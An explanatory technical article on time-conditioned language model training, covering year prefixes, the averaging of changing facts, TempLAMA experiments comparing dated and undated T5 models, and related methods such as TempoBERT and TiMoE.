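# Training language models with explicit timestamps and time-conditioned knowledge

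## Why undated training text is a problem for facts that change

A language model learns about the world by predicting text in large collections of web pages, books and news articles. Most of that text has no date attached. The missing dates don't matter for much of what the model learns, such as arithmetic, because those facts don't change. But athletes change teams and countries change governments, so a collection that spans ten years contains many sentences that were true when written but now contradict one another. One remedy is to attach a timestamp to each piece of text, usually its publication date, and train the model to predict words from both the surrounding text and the date.

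Experiments with and without such dates test whether knowledge becomes tied to time mainly when training supplies information about time. The results also matter for goals, because a model that learns facts without time limits unless training marks those limits might learn goals the same way. A goal without a time limit could concern outcomes after the end of the episode, the period whose results training rewards or penalises.

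### How a language model learns from text

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of the words "so long and thanks for", after which a model might put a probability of 0.44 on "all" and 0.33 on "the". (Strictly, models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

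In training, the model makes such a prediction at every position in billions of words of text. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability the model gives to the word that actually followed. It does this by trying to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of 1 for the right word gives a loss of zero, a half gives one bit, and a quarter gives two.

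Some models instead learn by masked-word prediction, in which the algorithm hides a word in a passage and the model predicts it from the words on both sides. For BERT, an early model of this kind, the algorithm picked 15% of the tokens at random, as Jurafsky and Martin describe. It replaced most of those with a blank, swapped a few for random words, left the rest unchanged, and computed the loss only on the tokens it had picked. The loss is again a negative logarithm, so the arithmetic below applies to both methods.

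Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model predicts general text in one of these ways and gains most of its factual knowledge. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a smaller, more specific collection. A present-day assistant goes through several such stages. It is trained first on requests paired with good answers (instruction tuning), then on judgements about which of two answers is better, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result and reward it. Because only these later stages use rewards, they matter more to the question about goals than pretraining does.

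### How the date gets lost

Developers usually have some date for a page when they collect it. Open models learn mainly from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of web snapshots, each with billions of pages, so every page has at least the date of its snapshot. But the date tends to be outside the running text. In the news collection used in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021), for instance, the dates came from each article's web address or the page's HTML.

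Cleaning can then remove or obscure the date information that remains. Jurafsky and Martin list removing duplicates and boilerplate (the repeated matter around a page's main text) among the standard steps. Removing boilerplate can easily remove a date line too. If an article appears in several snapshots, deduplication keeps only one copy, whose snapshot date may be years later than the article itself. Training programs also commonly shuffle the passages, so a passage's year can't be inferred from its neighbours.

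Dhingra and colleagues found that few sentences in their news collection gave a date in the text itself. Only about 3.9% named a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1% named the year the article was published.

### One player, two teams

An ordinary language model learns P(*y* | *x*), the probability of a word or name *y* given its context *x*. A time-conditioned model learns P(*y* | *x*, *t*), which also depends on the date *t*. For the context "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", the right answer was Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. The context is the same in both years, so only *t* can distinguish the two answers.

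To see what this does to training, suppose a collection contains 100 sentences about some player, worded identically up to the name of the team. Sixty date from 2017 and name team A. Forty date from 2019 and name team B. Without dates, the best a model can do is to put 0.6 on team A and 0.4 on team B, at an average loss per sentence of

0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) = 0.971 bits.

Any split other than 60/40 gives a higher loss. An even split gives 1 bit. A 90/10 split gives 1.42 bits, because putting only 10% on team B makes the loss very high on the forty sentences about it. So training pushes the model toward 60/40 and keeps it there for every year. With dates, the model can put all its probability on team A for 2017 and on team B for 2019, which reduces the loss to zero.

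Dhingra and colleagues call this effect averaging. Their example is LeBron James, whom some sentences place at the Cavaliers and others at the Lakers. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, a 2026 survey of search methods, describes the same effect, with distinct presidencies merging into a single blurred representation. "Averaging" is a slightly misleading word for what a user gets, because a program that always returns the most probable answer will return team A in every year, which is right for 2017 and wrong for 2019. Dhingra and colleagues trained Google's T5 model with and without a year in front of each example, and the version without years named Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011, when David Cameron held the office.

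The 60 and the 40 are counts of sentences, and they don't reflect how long the player spent at either club or which club is the current one. A second problem, which Dhingra and colleagues call forgetting, is that a model can completely lose facts from years with little coverage, because web collections contain more recent documents than old ones. A third problem is setting the model's confidence about the future. In twenty years Alaska will probably have the same capital but a different governor, so a model should be more confident about the capital. It can do so only if it has somehow tied each fact to a time, or at least to a rate of change.

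### What a date is worth

The saving in the example, 0.971 bits, is a case of a general formula. Write H(*Y* | *X*) for the average loss of the best possible predictor that has only the context, and H(*Y* | *X*, *T*) for that of the best possible predictor that also has the date. These quantities are conditional entropies, and the difference between them is the conditional mutual information of the answer and the date:

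I(*Y*; *T* | *X*) = H(*Y* | *X*) − H(*Y* | *X*, *T*).

For the player, this difference is 0.971 − 0. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, studied how much a predictor gains from information beyond what it already has, for loss functions in general. They showed that with more than two possible answers, conditional mutual information is the only measure of this gain, up to a constant factor, that meets one mild consistency requirement. The restriction to more than two answers applies only to this uniqueness result. *On Experiments* (2025) derives that with logarithmic loss the saving equals the mutual information for any finite set of answers, which includes the example with two teams.

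The formula gives zero in two situations. If the player stayed at one club throughout, the answer does not vary with time, so the date cannot improve the prediction. If the context already includes the date, as in "In the 2019 season she played for", a timestamp adds no information. Because mutual information is symmetric, the formula also equals H(*T* | *X*) − H(*T* | *X*, *Y*), and both terms are zero when the context determines the date. A timestamp therefore helps an ideal predictor only when the answer varies with time and the context leaves the date uncertain.

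Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the player moved in the middle of 2019, so that ten of that year's forty sentences still name team A. The undated split is now 70/30, which gives a loss of 0.88 bits. Knowing the year lowers the loss to 0.32 bits, a reduction of 0.56. Knowing the exact day would remove all 0.88. *On Experiments* gives the general rule, called the data processing inequality, that blurring a piece of information can never make it more useful for prediction. But if those ten sentences instead come from late 2019 articles that look back on the player's old club, a finer publication date may not help at all, because an article's publication date can differ from the time when the facts in it held. Dhingra and colleagues note this limitation of their own method.

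In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) indirectly measure how much of a model's knowledge is sensitive to time in this way. They took models trained on web snapshots from different years and scored each test item by how much its loss varied across models, relative to its average loss. Some items varied far more than others. However, a high score does not necessarily mean that the answer changed, because the score also rises when people merely write more about a subject in some years.

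Undated training can also leave the problem in place for a long time because pretraining lowers the average loss over all text, and most words do not depend on the year. If one token in a thousand is like the name of the player's team, with two equally likely answers when the date is unknown, then using dates perfectly lowers the average loss by only about a thousandth of a bit. Yet the model would name the player's team correctly every time instead of half the time. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) draws the same distinction between pretraining, which minimises the loss on whole records, and a question, which tests a single fact.

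### Where a model can get information about time

A temporal signal is anything in training that carries information about time. Dates in the text are the obvious example, but the 3.9% figure above suggests they are sparse. Names of products and politicians also narrow down the year, and so does grammar. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) finds that models without timestamps switch tense after "In [year] there" at about the year their training data ends. The order in which a text recounts events is a much poorer guide. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked 3,333 pairs of events in annotated articles and found that the text mentioned them in their true order in only 55.98% of cases, barely better than chance.

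A timestamp attached to the text covers every sentence, including those with no time cue of their own. The simplest form is a time prefix, a few words such as "year: 2014" in front of the training example. Prefixes can also carry other information. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), for example, puts each page's web address in front of its text. Once a model has been trained with time prefixes, a user can write "year: 2017" or "year: 2019" in front of the same question, and the answer can differ.

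The order of training is also a temporal signal, though it adds no words to the text. Suppose the model trains first on the sixty sentences from 2017 and then on the forty from 2019. During the second stretch every sentence names team B, so the weights drift toward B. *Specialists Learn Faster* points out that reordering the records leaves the overall objective unchanged, since the same hundred sentences give the same average loss for any fixed set of weights. Only the objective at each step changes. A timestamp also adds much less information within a chronological window than within a shuffled one, and in this example it adds none, because every sentence in the window has the same year. Training in order can therefore favour the latest answer, and may produce team B for 2019 just as timestamps would, but it doesn't give the model a variable that a user could set to 2017.

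### How the experiments measure it

Many of the experiments score answers with F1, which measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that are right) with recall (the share of the correct words that the model produced) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the correct answer is "Liverpool FC" and the model answers "Liverpool", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. F1 can also give partial credit to wrong answers, so "Manchester United" scores 0.5 when the correct answer is "Manchester City".

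Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits per token, and lower is better. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. In an example from the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, a model that gives three colours equal probability has a perplexity of 3. If each team's name counts as one token, the undated model of the player's team has a perplexity of 1.96, close to an even choice between two clubs, and the dated model has a perplexity of 1. Such differences are smaller on ordinary text, because many of its words do not depend on the date.

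Both scores measure only a model's output. To study its internal state, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that tries to read a quantity such as a year from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Qiu and colleagues object to reading too much into one such result, in which a probe recovered the years when people and things existed. A causal intervention tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher alters the activations directly, for instance by shifting them in the direction the probe associates with later years, and checks whether the answer changes. This kind of evidence is needed to identify a time-indexed representation, an internal state that varies with the date and changes the model's output. A timeless representation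 is the same whatever the date.

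## Experiments that put the year in front of the text

In a 2021 paper, published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2022, Dhingra and colleagues reported the first controlled test of adding a written date to training text. They trained copies of one model on the same news sentences, with and without the year in front, and asked each copy questions whose answers change over time. The copy trained with dates scored higher on nearly every measure, though usually by only one or two F1 points (on a scale from 0 to 100).

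### The news sentences and the TempLAMA questions

The training text came from CustomNews, a collection of dated web news. The team sampled a million articles from each year between 2010 and 2020, split them into sentences, and had a program hide the names and dates for the model to fill in. For example, a sentence from 2017 includes the phrase "the _X_ election could hit euro", where the missing word is "French". Hiding only names and dates concentrates training on words that require knowledge of the world to predict.

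News sentences test factual knowledge only loosely, because many of them describe passing events. The team therefore also built a question set, TempLAMA, from Wikidata, a public database in which many facts have start and end dates. They began with 482,000 facts that started or ended after 2010 and whose subject and object both had Wikipedia pages. From these they identified subjects whose answers changed over time, such as a footballer with several clubs. They kept the nine relations with the most such subjects, took the 1,000 most frequent subjects for each, and wrote a separate question for every year in which an answer held.

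This produced 50,310 fill-in questions covering 11 years. Employers (9,049 questions) and sports teams (9,033) are the largest groups. The others are about positions held, political parties, head coaches, chairpersons, heads of government, company owners and schools attended. If someone had two employers in the same year, either answer counts.

The team kept 70% of the questions for testing and 10% for validation, and mixed the remaining 20% into training at a rate of one per thousand news sentences. These training questions taught the models the expected form of an answer, such as "Liverpool F.C." instead of "Liverpool". They could not reveal the test answers, because no subject appeared in more than one part of the split. The models had to learn the test answers from the news or from earlier pretraining.

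### Three ways of training on the same years

Every model started from T5, which Google had pretrained on undated web text. Most experiments used the Large version, which has 737 million parameters. The team then trained each model for another 300,000 steps on news from 2010 to 2018, and held back 2019 and 2020 as future years that the news training did not cover.

The Uniform model was trained on shuffled sentences from all nine years, without dates. The Temporal model was trained on the same sentences, each with a prefix such as "year: 2014". Yearly was a set of nine models, one per year, with 6.6 billion parameters in total. Each test question went to the model for its year, and questions from after 2018 went to the 2018 model.

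Comparing Yearly with Uniform can't isolate the effect of the date, because Yearly also has nine times the parameters and training, and each of its models is trained on only a ninth of the articles. Uniform and Temporal have the same starting point, size, data, sampling and number of steps, and differ only in the prefix, so a consistent gap between them must come from the prefix.

However, the prefix is also present at test time. Uniform takes no date as input, so it must give the same answer to the question about Ronaldo's club in 2012 and 2019. The gap therefore measures the combined effect of having the date in training and in the question. It doesn't show how often Uniform would have been right if the question itself had named the year.

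### What the year added

| Model | TempLAMA F1, 2010–18 | TempLAMA F1, 2019–20 | News F1, 2010–18 | News F1, 2019–20 | News perplexity, 2010–18 | News perplexity, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (no date) | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 | 11.68 | 14.37 |
| Yearly (nine models) | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 | 13.62 | 23.30 |
| Temporal (year prefix) | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 | 11.33 | 13.58 |

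On TempLAMA questions about the training years, the prefix added 1.5 points. A T5 model trained on Wikipedia and the TempLAMA format, but not on the news, scored 17.8, so training on news without dates added about ten points, nearly seven times as much as the prefix did. A date helps a model choose among answers it has already learned, but even Temporal scored under 30, so most of the missing points probably come from facts that none of the models learned.

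Individual answers show the prefix working as intended. Asked for Peyton Manning's team in 2014, Uniform answered the Indianapolis Colts, his former team, and Temporal answered the Denver Broncos. Asked for Marissa Mayer's employer in 2011, Uniform answered Yahoo, which she joined the next year, and Temporal answered Google. Dhingra and colleagues picked these examples from the questions that Temporal got right and Uniform got wrong, so the examples show the kind of error Uniform made but not how often it made it. They found that Uniform often gave the answer that was most prominent over the whole period.

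Averaging also fits the results when answers are grouped by how long they stayed correct. Uniform did better than the single-year models on answers that held for many years, and worse on answers that held for less than five. In undated sentences, a short-lived answer usually appears less often than other answers to the same question, so averaging works against it. The single-year models avoid this problem but train on far fewer articles, which presumably hurts them on long-lasting facts. Temporal fell between the two and had the best overall score, as it can separate the years and still learn from all of them.

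Splitting the data hurt Yearly's performance on later news. Yearly had the best F1 on news from 2010–18, where many facts are short-lived, but scored below Uniform on news from 2019–20. Its perplexity on those later years was 23.30, compared with 14.37 for Uniform and 13.58 for Temporal.

Converting the perplexities to bits, as in the previous section, shows that the prefix saved about 0.04 bits per hidden token on 2010–18 news and 0.08 on 2019–20 news, far less than the 0.97 bits it saved for the player with two teams. Some of this saving may have little to do with facts, because the hidden words include dates, and a model given "year: 2014" can sometimes fill in a missing "2014" by copying it. TempLAMA is better evidence because none of its questions asks for a date.

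The prefix helped more on TempLAMA questions about 2019–20, where the gap grew to 2.4 points. Temporal was better at carrying forward facts that had not changed, but Dhingra and colleagues found that no model could predict the facts that changed after training. For a question about 2019, Temporal tends to give the answer from the end of its training period, which is often still right, while Uniform gives its most likely answer across all nine years. The 2018 model in the Yearly set has the same advantage as Temporal and scored nearly as well, at 21.8.

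In one published example that seems to contradict this, Temporal placed Nigel Farage in the Brexit Party in 2019, although the party launched only that year. The model may have learned of his membership before the news training began, because T5 was pretrained on web text from April 2019, when the party was already in the news. So 2019 was not a completely unseen year for any of the models.

The team also fine-tuned the models on CronQuestions, a set of 410,000 questions about dated facts. T5 without the news got 4.1% of the answers exactly right, Uniform 4.7% and Temporal 5.1%. The order is the same as before, but so few answers were correct that the result adds little evidence.

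### Larger models and longer periods

The effect depended on the size of the model. Averaged over all the years from 2010 to 2020, the TempLAMA scores were:

| T5 version | Parameters | Uniform | Temporal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 110 million | 20.7 | 20.5 | −0.2 |
| Large | 737 million | 26.6 | 28.2 | +1.6 |
| XXL | 11 billion | 28.4 | 30.5 | +2.1 |

The smallest model gained nothing on TempLAMA. A likely reason is that adding dates turns a single question about a player's team into up to nine separate facts, which a small model may not have room to store. On the news sentences, the smallest model gained 0.8 points and the other two gained 1.5 each, so the trend towards larger gains in larger models is clear only on TempLAMA.

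Although the gains in the table are modest, putting a few extra characters of date in front of each example improved the Large model's score on these questions nearly as much as a fifteenfold increase in parameters. The Large model with dates scored 28.2, almost the same as the XXL model without them. With only three model sizes to compare, any claim about whether the gain keeps growing far beyond 11 billion parameters is a guess.

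When Dhingra and colleagues extended the training period back to 2004, the gap narrowed slightly, from 1.5 points to 1.3 on news from 2010–18 and from 1.7 to 1.4 on news from 2019–20. They conclude that a longer period gives the Temporal model more to memorise and so requires a larger model. That is plausible, but differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points without error bars are weak evidence for it.

The change on 2004–09 news is larger. Before the extension, when neither model had trained on news from those years, Temporal led by 2.6 points (31.1 to 28.5). Afterward, both scored much higher and the lead fell to 1.5 points. The prefix was therefore most useful for years missing from the news training, in the past as well as the future. Perhaps a model trained with dates uses what it learned from its earliest years when the prefix is "year: 2006", much as it uses what it learned from its latest years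 for 2019.

### Confidence about years that had not happened yet

A model has no data on who will play for a team in ten years, but it can assign less probability to today's answer. To test this, the researchers took the TempLAMA questions that each model had answered correctly for 2018, asked them again for every year from 2019 to 2029, and measured how much the probability of the 2018 answer fell. In this test they gave Uniform the year too, by putting a phrase such as "In 2025," before the question.

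Every model became less confident as the year moved further into the future. Temporal's confidence fell faster on questions whose answer had changed at least once between 2010 and 2020 than on questions whose answer had stayed the same. This difference is sensible, because a player who has changed clubs before will probably do so again. The other models showed a smaller difference.

Another test used 86 handwritten statements about the future, in three groups. The answers change nearly every year in the first group (the host city of the Super Bowl), every few years in the second (the location of Tesla's headquarters), and never in the third (the location of the Statue of Liberty). Each answer is one of the 200 largest American cities or one of 249 countries, so the team could compute the entropy of the model's probabilities over a fixed list. The entropy is zero if the model puts all its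 probability on one city, and about 7.6 bits if it spreads that probability evenly over all 200.

The T5 model without news training had low entropy for all three groups in all years, so its predictions about the Super Bowl were as confident as those about the Statue of Liberty. Entropy rose over time for both Uniform and Temporal, and was highest for the facts that change most often. Temporal's entropy for the two slower groups stayed almost flat until 2022 and then rose. That is reasonable for a company headquarters but wrong for the Statue of Liberty, whose location is unlikely to change.

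Uniform's result counts against a strong version of the claim that knowledge needs timestamps to become tied to time. Uniform was trained on nine years of news without attached dates, yet it responded to a year in the question, and responded more strongly for facts that change often. It presumably learned this from the few sentences that name a year. Timestamps sharpened the pattern for the first few years after training. The test is weak, though. The authors chose the 86 statements themselves, and they point out that entropy mixes a model's lack of confidence with the number of plausible answers, which is higher for a question about countries than for one about cities with an American football team.

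### Adding a new year without losing the old ones

Eventually a model has to learn new facts. Retraining it from scratch takes a lot of compute, but training it only on new text makes it forget older facts. Dhingra and colleagues instead took the models trained on 2010–18 text and trained them for another 50,000 steps on a mixture, drawing a fraction α of the examples from 2019 and the rest from the earlier years.

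Uniform improved on 2019 but got worse on 2010–18 at every value of α. Temporal also improved on 2019, and it lost very little on the earlier years when α was at most 0.6. With α at 0.5, Temporal performed as well after 10,000 extra steps as a Temporal model retrained for 300,000 steps on all the data from 2010–19.

In the example of the player with two teams, training on the 2019 sentences without dates can make team B more likely only by making team A less likely. A year prefix lets training make team B more likely for 2019 while leaving the answer for 2017 mostly unchanged. Both cases still share the same weights, so the separation is incomplete, which is probably why the model still needs some old examples in the training mixture.

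This may be the paper's most useful result for developers, though it covers only one new year and a model with fewer than a billion parameters. Developers also still need to keep the old articles, which make up half of the update.

### Why the measured gain may be too small

A publication date is only a rough guide to when an article's facts held, so better labels would presumably help more. The team also used only whole years, which blurs changes within a year.

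The control also contained some dates, since about 3.9% of the news sentences name a year between 2010 and 2018. Dhingra and colleagues think these sentences probably explain Uniform's improvement. The experiment therefore compares dates in a few sentences with dates on all of them, and a model trained on text with no dates at all might have done worse than Uniform. Both problems make the measured benefit of the prefix smaller than the benefit of an accurate date over no dates at all.

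The effect of errors in TempLAMA is harder to determine. If Wikidata gives no start date for a fact, the team assumes the fact held from the beginning of the period, which makes some of the expected answers wrong. These errors could lower the score of a model that follows the year correctly more than the score of a model that ignores it, or they could add noise to both.

### Later repetitions

TempLAMA has stayed in use longer than the models it was made for. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (November 2026) still uses it to study models with seven to eight billion parameters. Fewer researchers have taken up the training method. In its overview of pretraining with temporal information, *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) calls the prefix simple yet effective, but the related methods it lists date from 2020 to 2023. Nobody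 appears to have published a repeat of the comparison between Uniform and Temporal using a large generative model of the kind behind present-day assistants.

Ninalga (2023), in *Keeping in Time*, used the same prefix to classify tweets as positive or negative. In one example tweet, the writer says they enjoy being single. With "year: 2018" in front, the classifier's output was 0.510, just above the threshold for a positive label, and with "year: 2023" it was 0.495, just below. The year affects the output, but a shift of 0.015 in one example is negligible. All the versions Ninalga compared had dates in their training text, so the experiment can't show whether the dates helped.

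The closest repetition is *Specialists Learn Faster*, by Sheng Zhao and Yuhao Zhu, from October 2026. They trained generative models of 110 to 682 million parameters from scratch on biographies of invented people. The smallest setting had 25,000 people, each with 1,000 records spread over 2000 to 2024. Each record gives six facts about a person. The birthday and birth city never change, while the employer changes about ten times. Zhao and Zhu made three versions of the text, in which all, none or a random half of the records start with a phrase such as "In 2010,". They trained on each version in shuffled and in chronological order.

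The shuffled versions with and without dates correspond to Temporal and Uniform, but this experiment has two advantages over the news experiment. A record's date is always the year in which its facts held, and every fact appears many times. Under these conditions the prefix worked almost perfectly. The shuffled model with dates on all its records answered well for every year tested, from 2005 to 2020. The 110-million model with dates on half of its records was right about 98% of the time when the question named a year. When the question named no year, it gave the latest answer only 25% of the time.

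T5's smallest version is about the same size and gained nothing on TempLAMA, so model size alone can't explain that failure. Rare facts and inaccurate dates probably account for much of it. The invented biographies leave out most of what makes real text difficult, so 98% is closer to an upper limit for real text than to a prediction of what a model would score on it.

*Specialists Learn Faster* also gives some support to the finding that models trained with dates need fewer steps to update. Zhao and Zhu counted the fine-tuning steps needed before a new fact, such as a person's new employer, became more probable than the old one. Among the shuffled models, those without dates needed 88, 116 and 118 steps at the three sizes, and those with dates needed 73, 90 and 87.5. This reduction of 17% to 26% is much smaller than the thirtyfold one Dhingra and colleagues found, but the measurements differ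 because they added a whole year of news, while Zhao and Zhu changed single facts.

The same experiments show that a year prefix is not enough by itself. In a shuffled stretch of training, the prefix can lower a model's loss by 0.69 bits per record. In a chronological stretch it can lower the loss by at most 0.01 bits, because a person's consecutive records agree about 99% of the time and the model can predict them well without using the year. Models trained chronologically answered questions about earlier years poorly, even though every record had a date. Dhingra and colleagues shuffled their news, so their result also depends on that choice.

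Zhao and Zhu then trained a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, on questions about 5,324 real facts that had changed, such as the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur. Many of the questions named a year. Accuracy on questions about past years rose from 40% to 99% for facts in the training set. For similar facts outside it, the model got wrong about a quarter of the past-year questions it had previously answered correctly. The model had memorised dated answers rather than become better at using dates in general. Zhao and Zhu also didn't train a version without years, so this experiment doesn't repeat their controlled comparison at the larger scale.

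Other large projects organize their training data by time but don't attach a date to each text. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a set of twelve separate 1.3-billion-parameter models, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024, so it is more like Yearly than Temporal. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained six-billion-parameter models on web snapshots to compare chronological with shuffled order. They left building models that explicitly account for when each text was written to future work.

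Adding prefixes to training text is practical at scale. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* reports that web-address prefixes made pretraining up to 33% faster. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up training but quality scores and topic labels did not, and *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained labels speed up training. A year is a coarse label, since millions of pages share it, so a developer who judges prefixes by training speed might see no reason to include one. But even if a year doesn't speed up training, it could still determine which answer the model gives when the answer has changed over time, such as whether a player's team is the Colts or the Broncos.

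## Other ways of supplying a date, and when a label helps

The simplest way to give a model a date is to write the year in front of the text, but researchers have tried others. Some hide the date during training and have the model predict it. Others supply it as numbers instead of words, or train a separate model on each period. Designs that use a single network are a better test of whether a model learns to tie facts to times, because a model trained on only one period doesn't have to learn to tell periods apart.

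### Predicting the date from the text

In *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models*, Rosin, Guy and Radinsky (2022) built TempoBERT from a 110-million-parameter version of BERT, the masked-word model described earlier. They added one token to its vocabulary for each period, put the right token in front of every sentence, and continued the training. When the algorithm hides a word, the model predicts it from the other words and the date, as with a year prefix. Because the date is also a token, the algorithm can hide it too, and the model then has to predict it from the words.

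Bayes' rule connects the two tasks:

P(*y* | *x*, *t*) = P(*y* | *x*) × P(*t* | *x*, *y*) / P(*t* | *x*).

For the player with sixty sentences about team A from 2017 and forty about team B from 2019, the probability of team A without a date is 0.6. A sentence that names team A certainly comes from 2017, and 60% of all the sentences come from 2017, so the probability of team A in 2017 is 0.6 × 1 / 0.6 = 1. A model that predicts undated text and dates sentences perfectly therefore has, in principle, the information it needs to answer for a particular year.

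Real sentences are much harder to date. Rosin and colleagues tested TempoBERT on *New York Times* sentences from 1981 to 2020, with 10,000 sentences per year and an average length of 22 tokens. It picked the right decade out of four 52.71% of the time, compared with 48.62% for the best of five other classifiers. It picked the right year out of forty 9.24% of the time, compared with 2.5% expected from guessing.

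The result depended heavily on how often the algorithm hid the date during training. When the date was always visible, the model later picked the right decade only 32.38% of the time. Hiding it as often as any other token raised this to 49.50%, and hiding it more often helped further. Training a model to read dates therefore does little to teach it to predict them, although part of the low score may be an artefact, because the model that always saw the date never had to produce a date token before the test. An ordinary BERT fine-tuned only to classify sentences by decade reached 53.08%, so TempoBERT isn't better at dating sentences than a dedicated classifier, but it has the advantage that a user can also give it a date.

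In their other test, Rosin and colleagues used the model to detect changes in word meaning. For each word, they collected sentences from two periods, hid the date, and measured how far apart the model's probabilities for the two periods were. If the sentences are easy to date, the use of the word has presumably changed. On posts by Liverpool football fans from 2011–13 and 2017, this score had a correlation of 0.637 with the fans' ratings of 97 words, compared with 0.490 for the best earlier method. On English texts from 1810–60 and 1960–2010, the correlation was only 0.208. They attribute this to writing style, which differs so much over a century that the model can date a sentence even if the word's use has not changed.

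A year prefix gives a model information about style as well as facts, so the model can use it to lower its loss and still fail to predict who played for which team. Neither evaluation of TempoBERT tested factual knowledge.

Wang, Jatowt and Cai (2024) removed the date from the input altogether. Their model, BiTimeBERT 2.0, also starts from BERT and continues training on about 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from January 1987 to June 2007, with three tasks:

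- The algorithm hides 30% of the time expressions in the text, such as "the 1990s", and 30% of the words that relate events in time, such as "before". It then hides other words until it reaches BERT's usual 15%.
- The model predicts the month in which the newspaper published the article, out of 246 months.
- The algorithm replaces half of the remaining names of people with names from other articles of the same month, and the model detects which ones it replaced.

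The third task relies on most people being in the news for only a few years. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding time information raised accuracy at identifying the person behind a name from 9.63% to 39.91%. Accuracy rose by only about 5 points for places and about 6.5 for organisations. This fits the rule that a date helps only when the answer varies with time.

To measure each task's contribution, the team trained several versions of the model for a shorter time, fine-tuned each one to date articles, and tested it on unseen articles from the same newspaper. With ordinary word masking, the model predicted the right year for 32.58% of articles. Detecting replaced names raised this to 32.94%, hiding time expressions to 34.71%, predicting the publication month to 45.25%, and all three tasks together to 50.00%. Most of the gain therefore came from predicting the publication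 month, which is very similar to the test itself. The fully trained model reached 54.45%, with an average error of about one year. On articles from the London *Times* between 1785 and 2009, it reached only 19.92% even after fine-tuning on that newspaper, with an average error of 42 years.

BiTimeBERT 2.0, like TempoBERT, uses one network to learn the connection between text and date. But it treats the date only as an output, so a user who wants to know who held an office in 2014 has to put the year in the question.

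### Dates as words and dates as numbers

A year prefix treats the date as text, although time is a quantity. *Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation* (Cao and Wang, 2022) compared text dates with numerical ones by fine-tuning BART, a model that generates one text from another. Cao and Wang supplied the date either as a sentence, such as "Today is 18 January 2015," or as three numbers for the day, month and year. A small additional layer turned these numbers into vectors like those BART uses for words. A larger number gives a longer vector in the same direction, so the vectors preserve the order of the dates. They tried each form in BART's encoder, which processes the input, and in its decoder, which generates the output, and compared all four versions with a BART that had no date.

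The models wrote the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies from their tables of facts, summarised BBC news articles, and continued Wikipedia passages using news articles as sources. The data collected for the biographies contained 4.3 million dated revisions of about 696,000 articles, from 2004 to 2021.

The versions with dates beat the one without in 49 of 56 comparisons, but the gains were small. On the continuation task, for instance, the written date raised a standard measure of overlap with the real text from 27.52 to 28.41. The numerical date did best on the biographies, where the input is a table, and the written date did best on the two tasks with ordinary text as input.

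Cao and Wang then changed only the dates. With the written form, the output changed too. Given an article of 9 February 2017 on News Corp's results, the model with a written date correctly described a loss for the three months to December. When they moved the date to August, the model wrote about the second quarter. With the numerical form, the outputs changed much less, and the changes they found on inspection had nothing to do with time. Three human judges also attributed none of the numerical version's gains in accuracy on the continuation task to a better date.

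The numerical date improved the scores even though the model hardly used it as a date. Cao and Wang suggest that it helps the model process other content, but they don't establish how. A higher score for a model with dates doesn't by itself show that the model has learned about time. Changing the date and checking whether the output changes is a much better test, and the TempLAMA questions already include it.

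It is less clear why the numbers failed. They may have failed because BART had been trained on many written dates before the experiment but never on these vectors. The scale may also be a problem. If the year enters as a plain number, the vectors for 2015 and 2016 differ in length by only about 0.05%. Another encoding might work better, so this experiment doesn't rule out numerical dates in general.

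Even with a written date, the model could choose the wrong quarter. When the team dated the News Corp article 9 March, the model wrote about the first three months of the year, which hadn't ended. It had learned to connect an article's date with the dates in its summary, but not that companies report on a quarter only after it ends.

### A separate model for each period

Instead of asking one network to keep the years apart, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained six. Each is a GPT-2-style model with 480 million parameters, trained from scratch on web pages from a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. For a question about 2020, a fixed rule excludes the models for later periods. The system then takes a weighted average of the remaining models' probabilities:

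P(next word) = Σ *w*ₖ × Pₖ(next word),

where Pₖ is the prediction of the model for period *k* and the weights *w*ₖ add up to 1. In the simplest version the weights are equal. In two others, a small additional network learns them from the text.

The rule excludes models from periods after the question's date but still allows models that are out of date. Suppose a player was at team A until the end of 2018 and at team B after that, and each model assigns probability 1 to the player's team in its own period. Four models are eligible for a question about 2020, and three of them predict team A. With equal weights, the system gives team A a probability of 0.75. This is the same averaging as before, but over models instead of sentences. Learned weights can reduce the problem by giving the latest model more weight.

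Faro and colleagues tested TiMoE on 10,063 multiple-choice questions whose answers change over time. The versions with learned weights did about 3% better than Falcon 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with around three billion parameters, and chose outdated answers less often. That is a good result for such small models, but it may also reflect differences in training data and in how the year was supplied. The larger models received the year in the question, while TiMoE received it as a setting that switched models off.

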